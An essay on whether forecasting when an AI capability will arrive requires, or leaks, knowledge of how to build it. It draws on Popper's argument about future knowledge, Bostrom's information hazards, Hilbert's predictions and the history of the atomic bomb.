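# Does forecasting when an AI capability will arrive require, or reveal, how to build it?

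## What a forecast says and what it could give away

AI forecasters estimate when AI systems will be able to do things they cannot do yet. One might write "AI will do X by 2028", where X is a capability such as running a chemistry laboratory unaided. Another might write "AI will do X by 2028 because methods A and B fit together". Readers can check both forecasts in the same way at the end of 2028. Until then, the second is more useful to a company that wants to build X, because it gives the company two methods to try.

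The requirement claim is that a reliable forecast of a capability needs design-level knowledge of it, meaning knowledge of a method detailed enough to help a competent team build it. The claim covers only reliable forecasts because anyone can guess a year and be right by luck. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it, and the requirement claim applies his argument to AI. The leak claim is that publishing a forecast, or the reasons for it, helps others build the capability sooner.

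Either claim can be true while the other is false. Suppose an engineer expects X by 2028 because her team has combined A with B and seen the early results. Her forecast depends on knowing the design, but if she publishes only the year, she doesn't reveal it. Something similar has happened. *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated*, an essay by someone at an AI organisation, describes how the writer and colleagues felt confident that AI's handling of language and images would improve a lot between 2020 and 2022. They knew of projects under way at their own organisation and at others. If they had announced the expectation without mentioning the projects, a competitor would have learned little about how to copy them.

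Moore's law is a contrasting case. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate and predicted that the doubling would continue. He had no design for the chips of 1985, but his forecast may well have sped up their development. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, quotes Moore's later view that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every firm knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the curve. The American semiconductor industry's association used the law as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, so that firms and governments could plan around the same dates. Moore was a participant, and we can't know what would have happened without his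 forecast, but the example shows how a forecast could speed up invention even if it doesn't explain how to build anything.

The AI capability that people argue about most is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. A person's "timelines" are their probabilities for when very capable AI will arrive. Many forecasters base their dates on "compute", the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system, counted in arithmetic operations.

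How a forecast words the capability can matter more than anything else in it. Sarma and colleagues describe a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. Full automation of labour sounds similar but also requires employers to put the machines to work, and its median date was 2116, 69 years later.

### Kinds of forecast and what each asks of the forecaster

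In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. They sorted predictions by content and, separately, by method. The content categories were dated predictions, scenarios ("if this happens, that will follow"), plans ("if someone does this, it will work") and statements about the field as a whole, such as that AI needs a new theory of knowledge. The methods were causal models, trends extended without a causal model, comparison with a wider class of similar cases, philosophical argument, and the authority alone of an expert or a non-expert.

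The claim that forecasting an AI capability requires knowing how to build it is about the forecaster's method, while the claim that forecasting reveals how to build it is mostly about what the forecaster writes down, so it is useful to consider method and content separately.

An *arrival-date forecast* gives a date, or a probability for each date, by which a stated capability will exist. For example, *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that in 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, put a 50% chance on AGI by 2028. Such a date could come from a hunch, a fitted curve or an unpublished result, and a reader who sees only the number cannot tell which.

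Some evidence on this comes from a mistaken finding. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, and people have repeated this ever since, including Sarma and colleagues in 2026. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column for whether a predictor was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded whether the prediction rested on "expert authority", which roughly meant an expert's judgement with no further justification. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Sotala (2016), in a post also titled *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, accepted the correction. The comparison was therefore closer to one between dates given without reasons and dates given with them, and the two sets looked much alike.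 Grace thought the categories too muddled to support much, and suggested that whether somebody mentions reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil gave nearly the same date whether or not he cited hardware trends.

A *mechanism forecast* also gives the method by which the capability will be reached. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, it combines a date with a plan. It is the most demanding kind of forecast to make, because the forecaster has to know of A and B, judge that together they suffice, and estimate how long it will take to combine them. Even so, it can require much less than design-level knowledge. "By 2028, because computers will be bigger" names a mechanism, but nobody could build anything from it, and a forecaster may be right that A and B fit together without knowing how to combine them.

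*Trend extrapolation* extends a measured quantity forward at its past rate. Sarma and colleagues put the growth in training compute for the leading models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by between 4⁵ and 6⁵, or about 1,000 to 8,000 times. Anyone with the data can do this calculation with almost no understanding of X, but it gives only an amount of compute. To forecast X from that amount, the forecaster has to assume that enough compute will produce X, which is already a belief about how X works.

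Armstrong and Sotala made much the same complaint about predictions of the form "Moore's law, hence AI". They distinguished grind, meaning progress that comes from large amounts of work and money, from insight, meaning progress that depends on a new idea. People forecast grind fairly well, but insight is much harder to forecast. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians seldom predicted when it would be proved. Forecasting AGI is harder still, because the Riemann hypothesis was clearly stated and lacked only a proof, whereas nobody can list the insights that AGI might still need.

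They concluded that a forecaster who extrapolates grind must first argue that only grind remains. One of the few predictions they credited with doing so was about whole brain emulation, which means scanning a human brain and simulating the scan on a computer, and that prediction described a method. This gives the requirement claim some support even for trend forecasts, because a forecaster can extrapolate a curve without a design but may need part of one to be confident that the curve leads to X.

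How much of one depends on the trend. Armstrong and Sotala also tested Moore's law by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the law would have survived. It seemed to need little beyond a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. A trend that sturdy can be extended by someone who knows nothing about transistors. (If they are right, it also counts a little against Moore's remark about self-fulfilling prophecy, since chips might have followed the curve had he never published it.)

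A *conditional forecast* ties the date to something that may or may not happen, for example "if spending on compute stops growing, AI will do X five years later". Sarma and colleagues want more of these because an official who is told that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows very little about whether a given policy would change that chance. To work that out, the forecaster needs to know what affects the date, which a plain extrapolation doesn't show. A forecaster who shows that the date depends on compute tells companies what to buy as well as telling governments what to limit.

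### Data, ideas and attention

Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) provides terms for discussing the claim that a forecast could leak how to build a capability. It defines an information hazard as a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information, and it catalogues many types. Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious the harms are, or to weigh them against the benefits of openness, so the paper can identify ways a forecast might do damage but cannot settle whether forecasts do. Three of the types are relevant here.

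A *data hazard* comes from specific detail, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea that is harmful even without such detail. Bostrom's example is the idea of using fission to make a bomb, which may be "all the guidance a suitably prepared developer requires". An *attention hazard* arises when someone points at ideas or data that are already public. Anyone looking for a way to do harm has an enormous number of possibilities to search, and a person who singles out the potent ones does part of that search for them. Bostrom notes that the better people working on defence identify their own worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

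The reasons given for a forecast can contain both ideas and data. "Methods A and B fit together" may be an idea hazard. If the forecaster adds the settings that made them fit, or measurements showing how performance rises as B gets larger, the forecast also carries a data hazard. How much harm follows depends on whether the reader is, in Bostrom's phrase, "suitably prepared". A team that already has A and B running may need only the hint, while a team with neither gains almost nothing from it.

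The date reveals much less, at most that X is possible and not far off. Bostrom thinks that merely demonstrating something, such as a nuclear explosion, makes others more likely to succeed in copying it. But a forecast doesn't demonstrate anything, so readers can rely only on their trust in the forecaster. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that X is within reach. It then sees a date published by a forecaster who would publish one 80% of the time if X were within reach and 20% of the time if it were not. By Bayes' rule, the company's estimate should rise to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%. If the forecaster would have published a date either way, the estimate should stay at 10%.

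If forecasting when a capability will arrive requires knowing how to build it, then a date from someone with a good forecasting record is a sign that a workable method exists and that this person has seen it.

Publicity can bring the attention hazard even when the methods have been in textbooks for years. If the head of a large AI company and an anonymous commenter publish the same sentence, only the executive's will lead other companies' boards to ask why they are not working on the capability. Bostrom warns against assuming that further discussion of an idea is harmless because the idea is already public. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, since an adversary may infer that it is valuable and look harder for it. This complicates the obvious remedy of publishing the date and withholding the reasons, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit,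 did with its reasons for expecting AGI soon.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information, but the leak claim also applies to false forecasts. If people believe a forecast that X will arrive by 2028, they may put money and work into X even if the forecast turns out to be wrong by twenty years.

### Why safety depends on the answer

People who want AI development to go safely have strong reasons to want forecasts. Safety research, security measures and laws all take time, so which of them are worth starting depends partly on how much time there is. Sarma and colleagues report that in wargames held in 2024, the policies participants recommended varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much lead time they thought they had.

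Regulators have begun to ask developers for dates. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that makers of the most advanced models can follow to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The code divides serious risks into tiers. Companies that sign it estimate when they will have a model beyond the highest tier that any of their existing models has reached. They may give a range or a probability distribution, and they must justify the estimate and state their assumptions and uncertainties.

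So the Commission wants forecasts that give reasons as well as dates, from the people most likely to know those reasons. The AI Act's confidentiality rules cover what the companies send to the Commission's AI Office, so few people will see it. The code also lets companies draw on forecasts made jointly with other developers. In March 2026, a taskforce of signatories discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide view, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Combining estimates would also obscure anything one company's date might reveal about its progress.

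A correct forecast may help less than it seems. The insider who foresaw the advances of 2020 to 2022 writes in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* that foreseeing them "didn't help us prepare that much". People still had to examine each system as it appeared, because they could not have anticipated some of its risks. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and win over those who had ignored the earlier forecasts. This is one person's recollection of one period, but that person had the foresight that, according to the requirement claim, is so hard to get.

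A forecast could also bring forward the thing it warns about. Sarma and colleagues think that optimistic forecasts attract funding and talent and so may accelerate development, while pessimistic ones may slow it. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* argues that those driving the hype present AGI as imminent to justify swift investment and light regulation. The date can serve that purpose without teaching engineers anything. People who want the opposite policy can also use the same date, and Sarma and colleagues treat the possibility of AGI within one to four years as a reason for governments to prepare urgently.

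## Popper's argument that future knowledge cannot be predicted

Karl Popper published his argument in 1957, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*. He used "historicism" to mean the view that social science should predict the course of history, and can do so by discovering history's laws or trends. Marxism was the example that mattered most to him. He had worked out the book's main arguments by 1935, but he came to think they showed only that historicism was a poor method, according to *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog essay on the preface. In the preface he claimed to refute historicism on logical grounds alone.

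The refutation has five steps, which the blogger Vaden Masrani, in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, reprints in full. Slightly shortened, they are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
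4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history, meaning a science that does for history what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Therefore historicism aims at something impossible.

Only the first two steps are premises. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, uses the case of Thomas Malthus to show how they lead to the third. Malthus forecast mass starvation because population was growing and resources were finite. He reasoned from the science of his day and could not take account of what people would later learn about growing food, managing land and controlling population. The starvation he forecast did not happen.

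Few people dispute the first premise, so the argument depends mostly on the second. Popper thought it convincing in itself that, if human knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?* argues that if someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, the internet would have been part of the knowledge of 1957 and not a future discovery.

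Popper immediately limited the argument. It rules out historical forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge can affect the developments they predict. It still allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, which economists use to test their theories. McDonough's example of a permitted forecast is that the American economy will grow by 2 to 3% over the next year if Congress makes a precisely specified set of tax cuts.

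This exemption for conditional forecasts helps technology forecasters less than it helps economists. "If governments restrict chip sales, companies will train smaller models" can come true without any new discovery. But "If companies train larger models, AI will run a chemistry laboratory" may depend on discoveries that nobody has made. Popper's argument applies to that forecast unless training larger models is enough to produce the capability.

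Some of Popper's admirers take the argument much further than he did. Brett Hall, who popularises the ideas of the physicist David Deutsch, held that every prediction involving people is a prophecy. Masrani replied in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?* that such predictions cannot all be wrong. If they were, a tenant could predict that the landlord won't mind unpaid rent, conclude that this prediction must be wrong, and so correctly predict that the landlord will be angry. Masrani thinks Popper's result applies to undated claims such as "a technological singularity is coming", but not to forecasts of specific events under specific conditions at specific times. Adding a date doesn't seem enough to exempt a forecast, though. It makes the forecast easier to check, but "AI will do X by 2028" depends on new knowledge just as much as "AI will do X someday".

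### The proof in *The Open Universe*

Popper admitted that his one-sentence reason for the second premise was not a proof. He published a fuller argument in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, most of which he had written by 1962. He credited that argument's technique to a communication he received from the mathematician Alan Turing in about 1950.

The book is about determinism, and its target is the demon imagined by the physicist Pierre-Simon Laplace, an intelligence that knows every law of nature and the position and speed of every particle, and so can calculate the whole future. Popper replaced the demon with a predictor that could exist. Takács's *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will* lists the properties he gave it. The predictor knows all the universal laws of physics and can do any relevant calculation in logic or mathematics. It is also a physical thing, and it is part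 of the system whose future it predicts. The proof depends mostly on these last two premises, and it is supposed to hold even in a deterministic world.

Suppose such a predictor is a computer that is asked at noon what it will have printed by one o'clock. In outline, the argument starts from the fact that the computer is physical, so each of its operations takes time. What it prints by one o'clock depends on every operation it performs after noon, including those it spends on this question. To calculate the answer, it has to work through a description of all these operations, and working through the description of each one takes at least one operation. It therefore finishes calculating its result when it produces the result, or later, which is too late to predict it.

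Popper extended this reasoning from one computer to a group of predictors that exchange their results, because such a group makes up one larger predictor. A scientific community is a group of this kind, so it cannot predict its own future results by scientific methods. This is the second premise of the 1957 argument.

The outline has a gap, because some predictors can predict their own results. A computer that prints "7" in answer to every question, for example, can predict its output without working through each operation. It can be proved, however, that no predictor can predict all of its own results, and the proof is related to one that Turing published in 1936.

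Turing's "halting problem" is to write a program that can tell, for any program and any input, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. If such a program existed, someone could write a second program that runs the first to predict its own behavior and then does the opposite, running forever if the prediction is that it will finish and finishing if the prediction is that it will run forever. The first program would be wrong about the second, so no program can give the right answer in every case.

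Takács describes a version with light bulbs. A superintelligent predictor must predict whether a blue or a red bulb will light at noon by pressing a blue or a red button at 11:59. A simple circuit detects which button it pressed and lights the other bulb. Let P be the prediction and E the event, with 1 for blue and 0 for red. The prediction is correct if P = E, but the circuit ensures that E = 1 − P. Both can hold only if P = ½, which neither button represents, so the predictor will fail even if it knows everything about the circuit.

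Philosophers disagree about whether this failure depends on the system learning the prediction. In 2010 Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers argued that it requires three conditions: the predictor is part of the universe, the system finds out what it predicted, and the system then acts against the prediction. On their account, a predictor that kept its answer secret would have been right. Victor Gijsbers replied in 2023 that the problem has the same structure as the halting problem and arises wherever the system can carry out the predictor's calculation, even if the prediction is kept secret. Takács agrees with Gijsbers and adds that a predictor trying to foresee its own decision cannot keep the answer from itself.

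AI forecasters don't need to settle this dispute, because both sides are discussing a predictor that has to be right every time. The biologist John Maynard Smith, reviewing *The Open Universe* in the *London Review of Books*, found it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future "with certainty". Someone who gives AI a 30% chance of doing X by 2030 claims neither certainty nor a method that would work for every other invention.

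### Predicting someone else's discovery

The proof concerns predictors that predict themselves, but many forecasters have no part in the work they forecast. Popper thought that to reliably predict what another person will discover, a forecaster would need to know much of what that person knows, since any of it might bear on the discovery. That makes such predictions difficult in practice but not contradictory, so the argument is weaker for outside forecasters.

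Lohse (2024), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, rejects several arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, and discusses a model by the economist Thomas Schelling. In the model, two types of household live on a grid, and a household moves if too many of its neighbours, say more than 70%, are of the other type. The grid separates into uniform neighbourhoods, although no household wanted anything so extreme. Nobody can tell from the rule alone that this pattern will form, but a computer can simulate the moves much faster than real families make them. Lohse counts the result as a genuine prediction.

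If someone simulates a research team in enough detail to show what the team will discover, the simulation has to reproduce the team's reasoning. It therefore produces the discovery before the team does, and whoever runs it can see the discovery in its output. The better the simulation predicts the content of the discovery, the less is left to invent. A cruder simulation that tracked only how many people work on a problem and how often similar problems are solved could predict when the discovery will happen without revealing what it is.

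Popper also considered a forecaster who predicts the marks a scientist will write on paper but doesn't understand them. His argument still holds, because the forecaster could write the same marks today and somebody else could read them. A complete forecast of a discovery's content therefore reveals the discovery, whether or not the forecaster understands it.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

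Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect", after the Greek legend in which a prophecy helps bring about the murder it foretells. Keeping a forecast secret avoids the effect, but a society that wants to predict its own future would then also have to predict whether it will keep the secret, which may depend on what it learns in the meantime.

McDonough thinks Marx's forecast of revolution suffered from this effect. Marx explained which conflicts inside capitalism would destroy it, so capitalists could read him and change their practices to prevent the revolution. McDonough offers no evidence that employers changed course because of Marx, but the example shows why a forecast's reasons can matter more than its date. Capitalists would not have learned which practices to change from a bare prediction that capitalism would fall by 1900.

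But publishing a forecast doesn't always make it wrong. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that a forecaster can often allow for the public's reaction. Let x be the published forecast and f(x) the outcome once people have reacted to it. The forecaster needs a value for which x = f(x). If x can be any number in a fixed range, f(x) stays in that range, and small changes in x cause only small changes in f(x), then a theorem of topology guarantees that such a value exists.

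Suppose an AI capability would arrive in 2040 if nobody published a forecast. Publishing any date attracts investment that brings the arrival forward by two years, plus six months for each year the date falls before 2040. A forecast of 2040 will be wrong, because the capability will arrive in 2038. Publishing "2038" brings the arrival forward to 2037. Publishing "2036" brings it forward by two years plus another two, to 2036, so the forecast comes true. The light-bulb circuit has no such solution because its reaction jumps from one extreme to the other.

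The forecaster in this example needed to know how investors respond to dates, which is hard enough, but not how to build the capability.

### MacIntyre's wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attended Popper's lectures as an undergraduate, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre*. In *After Virtue* (1981) he gave a version of Popper's argument that does not involve computers. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that the wheel will be invented within ten years, and his companion asks what a wheel is. He explains by describing the rim, spokes, hub and axle, then realises that nobody will invent the wheel in the next ten years because he has just invented it. Predicting the invention requires explaining what a wheel is, which amounts to inventing it.

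MacIntyre restricted this argument to radical conceptual innovation, meaning inventions that consist mainly of a new concept. The wheel suits his version because it is so simple that describing it nearly amounts to designing it. But the Stone Age forecaster would still have to carve a hub that turned freely on its axle without splitting. Most modern inventions require much more work after someone has described them. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a television set.

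The Stone Age forecaster could also have described the wheel by what it would do: "Within ten years, somebody will find a way for one ox to pull what now takes four." The other person can understand and check this prediction without being told about a rim or an axle. A wheel, a better harness or a smoother road could make it true. AI forecasters usually describe capabilities this way. For example, "AI will run a chemistry laboratory unaided" describes a job that people already do, but not the machine that will do it.

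Describing the job does reveal something, since it may lead a listener to look for a way to do it. If nobody had thought of making oxen pull more, the prediction would contain a new and perhaps valuable idea. But knowing what to look for is much less than design-level knowledge.

### What the philosophers replied

An essay in Mises Wire, which is published by a libertarian economics institute, makes a more direct objection. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge that people will have later and do not have now, so it is true by definition that nobody has it now. A professor might similarly tell a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because it is impossible to know the answers to questions one doesn't know the answers to. The reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Nor does Popper's definition show that people will learn things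 that nobody anticipated. The essay treats this as a good bet based on past experience, but that is historical evidence, and Popper had promised a logical proof.

This objection succeeds against the one-sentence version. It is less damaging to the 1982 proof, which is based on what physical predictors can calculate and doesn't depend on a definition of future knowledge. The essay also points out that people can know some important things about the future without knowing everything about it. Even if Popper was right, they might know that capitalism is doomed.

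Popper's critics in academic philosophy were just as harsh. Peter Urbach asked in the title of a 1978 paper whether any of Popper's arguments against historicism was valid, and Peter Clark wrote in *Popper on Determinism* (1995) that Urbach had criticised some of them effectively. Eerik Lagerspetz defended Popper's argument about future knowledge against several critics in 2004 but concluded that it rests on a weak form of historicism. The first premise, "the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history", supports that conclusion because it is itself a general claim about how history works, and Popper needs it to hold in the future as well as the past.

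Some philosophers regard successful prediction as the test of scientific knowledge. Rosenberg (1993), in *Scientific innovation and the limits of social scientific prediction*, endorses that test and treats the difficulties in stating it precisely as technicalities. If Rosenberg is right about the test and Popper is right about innovation, a social science whose subject keeps changing because of new inventions will have difficulty passing it.

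McDonough defends Popper against Marx but finds an exception. The second premise excludes only predictions by "rational or scientific methods". The historian Oswald Spengler, who forecast the decline of the West, claimed to rely on a kind of intuition, so McDonough thinks the argument doesn't apply to him. It also doesn't apply to an AI researcher who names a year on instinct, but readers still need a reason to trust that instinct, such as a record of accurate forecasts.

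### The content of a discovery and its date

Popper's sentence about today and tomorrow does not distinguish between predicting what people will discover and predicting when they will discover it. His argument is strong against predicting what they will discover. Whether it also applies to predicting when depends on whether the forecaster can identify the discovery without already having it, which is easy if somebody has already stated the problem it would solve.

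The Riemann hypothesis is a good test because its wording has not changed since Bernhard Riemann stated it in 1859. Riemann studied a function that is initially defined by the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … and can be extended to nearly all complex numbers s. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all the remaining zeros have real part ½, which, if true, would tell mathematicians a great deal about how the prime numbers are spread out.

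In 1900, two people who had no idea how to prove the Riemann hypothesis could have bet on the year in which somebody would prove it. They would have agreed on what the bet meant, and experts could have judged whether a proof was correct. For the same reason, when the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars in 2000 for a solution to each of seven problems, including this one, it could write the rules without having a solution. Nobody in MacIntyre's Stone Age could have offered a prize for the wheel by name, but a chief could have offered one for moving heavy stones.

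People can bet on when an old problem will be solved even if the proof needs concepts that nobody has yet. A discovery can therefore be a new concept and also the solution to an old problem, and people can forecast its date because they already know the problem.

Popper is still partly right here. Anyone who *knew* in 2000 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would arrive by 2050 would also have known that the hypothesis was true, since nobody can prove a falsehood. The forecaster would already have had part of the future knowledge, the answer but not the proof. A probabilistic forecast is less constrained, but the chance it gives to a proof by 2050 cannot be higher than the chance that the hypothesis is true. A mathematician who was 90% sure of the hypothesis could therefore give at most 90% to a proof by any date. This limit does not apply to a forecast that somebody would settle the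 question one way or the other.

None of this shows that people could forecast the date well. Armstrong and Sotala observed that mathematicians seldom tried, and the best-known attempt went badly. The mathematician Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which David Hilbert, a leading mathematician of the time, compared three open problems. Hilbert hoped to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in his lifetime. He thought the youngest people in the room might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that nobody present would live to see a proof that 2 raised to the power √2 is transcendental, meaning that it solves no polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. He had the order backwards. Mathematicians proved the third by about 1930, Andrew Wiles completed the proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still unproved.

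Three problems from one lecture are not much evidence, and Siegel recalled the remarks years later. But Hilbert knew as much about these problems as almost anyone alive, and apparently he still couldn't tell how far away the proofs were without having them. This somewhat supports the requirement claim as a rule of thumb, even though it isn't logically necessary.

A forecaster could also have estimated the chance of a solution from how often similar problems are solved, without knowing anything about the zeta function. Mathematicians solved one of the seven Clay problems, the Poincaré conjecture, about three years after the prizes began. The other six were still open at the end of 2025, after about 25 years. That makes one solution in roughly 6 × 25 + 3 = 153 problem-years, or a chance of about 0.65% a year for each problem. At that rate, the Riemann hypothesis had about a 6% chance of being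 solved within the next ten years. This estimate isn't very informative, because one solution is far too few to fix a rate and the calculation treats seven very different problems as equally hard.

Someone who expected AI to become much better at mathematics would have given a higher figure, again without knowing any of the proof. But to say how much higher, that person would have needed a view on whether proving the hypothesis would take more of the same reasoning or something new, and on whether AI systems could supply it. Such a view about methods is far less than a proof, but more than the two people who made the bet needed to agree on its terms.

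### What survives for technology forecasts

Popper's argument holds for complete mechanism forecasts, which describe exactly how a future system will work. A forecaster needs the design to make such a forecast and reveals the design by publishing it. An incomplete mechanism forecast requires and reveals only the parts of the design it describes.

The 1982 proof adds that no research community can have a method that correctly lists all of its future discoveries. The discoveries missing from the list may affect when the others happen. An unforeseen technique could bring a capability forward by years, or an unforeseen obstacle could delay it. Forecasters can widen their ranges to allow for this, but they can't calculate the right width from discoveries they don't yet know about. Extending a trend doesn't remove the problem, since a trend, unlike a law of nature, can stop. Max Daniel, then at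 Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in an exchange with Masrani that predicting advanced AI is harder than predicting the climate but not a different kind of task. Popper's argument supports Masrani on this point, because a new idea can change the course of AI research but not the physics of carbon dioxide.

Popper's argument does not rule out forecasting when a capability will arrive if people can already describe the capability and would recognise it. Nor does it show that such forecasts require knowing how to build the capability. A person who forecasts that AI will run a chemistry laboratory by 2028 needs a description of the laboratory's work, which any chemist can supply, and an estimate of how far present systems are from doing it. How much of a design she needs to make that estimate well is a question about evidence, and Hilbert's lecture suggests that she sometimes needs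 a lot of it.

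## The atomic bomb: who could forecast it, and what gave it away

The history of the atomic bomb is better evidence than Hilbert's lecture, because many of the people who made forecasts about the bomb left letters, patents and secret reports, and several went on to build it.

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who talked of using atomic energy was talking "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he limited the remark to "the means at present at our disposal" and to what physicists knew at the time. With that qualification he was right, since physicists could then get only tiny amounts of energy out of nuclei. But *Nature* left the qualification out of its summary, and a biographer quotes Rutherford as believing that people were unlikely ever to get commercially useful energy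 from atoms. That broader forecast failed, as a team in Chicago ran the first nuclear reactor in 1942 and power stations followed in the 1950s.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had just fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was thinking about it on a walk when an idea came to him as he crossed a street. If some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. One split nucleus would lead to 2 more, then 4, then 8, and after 80 rounds to about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

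Szilard didn't know which element would do this. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because physicists were using the wrong mass for helium. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction. The application included the idea of a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can keep the reaction going. He gave the patent to the British Admiralty because he saw no other way to keep it secret. Other physicists showed little interest. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he couldn't make the process work. A few weeks later he learned that chemists in Berlin had split uranium.

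In 1934 Szilard had the right general mechanism, which let him take seriously a possibility that Rutherford had dismissed. But he couldn't predict from the mechanism when a bomb would arrive, or even whether one would.

The novelist H. G. Wells had predicted the dates more accurately with much less knowledge. In *The World Set Free*, which he wrote in 1913, he put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933 and a war fought with atomic bombs in 1956. Physicists made the discovery in 1934, and the United States used the bomb in 1945. But nobody in 1913 had any reason to trust these dates, and Szilard, who read the book in 1932, took it for fiction. Wells mattered more for his influence on Szilard, who said he kept his patent secret because the novel had shown him what a chain reaction would mean.

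### Fermi's ten per cent

When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that fission research should stay secret. Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons and that someone could make a chain reaction. Rabi asked what "remote" meant, and when Fermi said ten per cent, Rabi answered that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it.

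The story is now popular in arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI's dangers, has used it to argue that even leading experts can't see an invention coming, and *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells it. Szilard is the only source for it. His wife taped him telling it to visitors in about 1960, and it appeared in print in 1968, after both he and Fermi had died. In *Scientists with a secret*, the historian Spencer Weart relies on letters and telegrams for much of his account of these months, but on Szilard for this conversation.

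Even if Szilard remembered the number correctly, one success doesn't show that ten per cent was a bad estimate. At the time, nobody had tested whether fission released neutrons. Fermi soon set up an experiment to find out, and by mid-March his group and Szilard's had both detected the neutrons.

A chain reaction grows only if each fission causes more than one further fission on average. The Columbia physicists estimated that each fission releases about two neutrons. More than half of those neutrons would have to cause another fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true value is about 2.5 neutrons, which lowers the required fraction to 40%. Fermi couldn't have given a much better forecast in January without knowing the number of neutrons per fission, and anyone designing a reactor needed the same number.

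### An estimate that was also a design

Even after these measurements, most physicists doubted that anyone could make a bomb. Natural uranium is 99.3% uranium-238, which absorbs many neutrons without splitting. Mixing the uranium with water slows the neutrons and reduces this loss, but it also slows the reaction, so the uranium would blow itself apart after releasing only about as much energy as an ordinary explosive. Such a bomb would have needed tons of uranium. Weart thinks Fermi, Niels Bohr and the French physicists were entirely right to consider it unlikely.

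Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees at the University of Birmingham, thought of a different bomb. Reed (2025) recounts in *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* that around February 1940 Frisch asked Peierls what would happen to a large piece of pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits easily. Peierls had published a formula for critical mass a few months earlier but had not put numbers into it.

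Frisch and Peierls (1940) calculated the critical mass of uranium-235 for the British government in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*. A neutron released inside a sphere of uranium-235 either splits another nucleus or escapes through the surface. A larger sphere has less surface relative to its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes. At the critical radius, fission produces neutrons as fast as the sphere loses them. Frisch and Peierls put this radius at 0.8 times the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. They took that distance to be 2.6 centimetres, which gives a radius of about 2.1 centimetres. At their assumed density of 15 grams per cubic centimetre, the mass is (4/3)π × 2.1³ × 15, or about 600 grams.

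This number amounted to a forecast that a bomb could be built. Separating uranium-235 is extremely slow, so a critical mass of several tons would have made a bomb impractical. Frisch and Peierls estimated that 100,000 separation tubes could produce 100 grams a day. At that rate, the kilogram they suggested for a bomb would take ten days.

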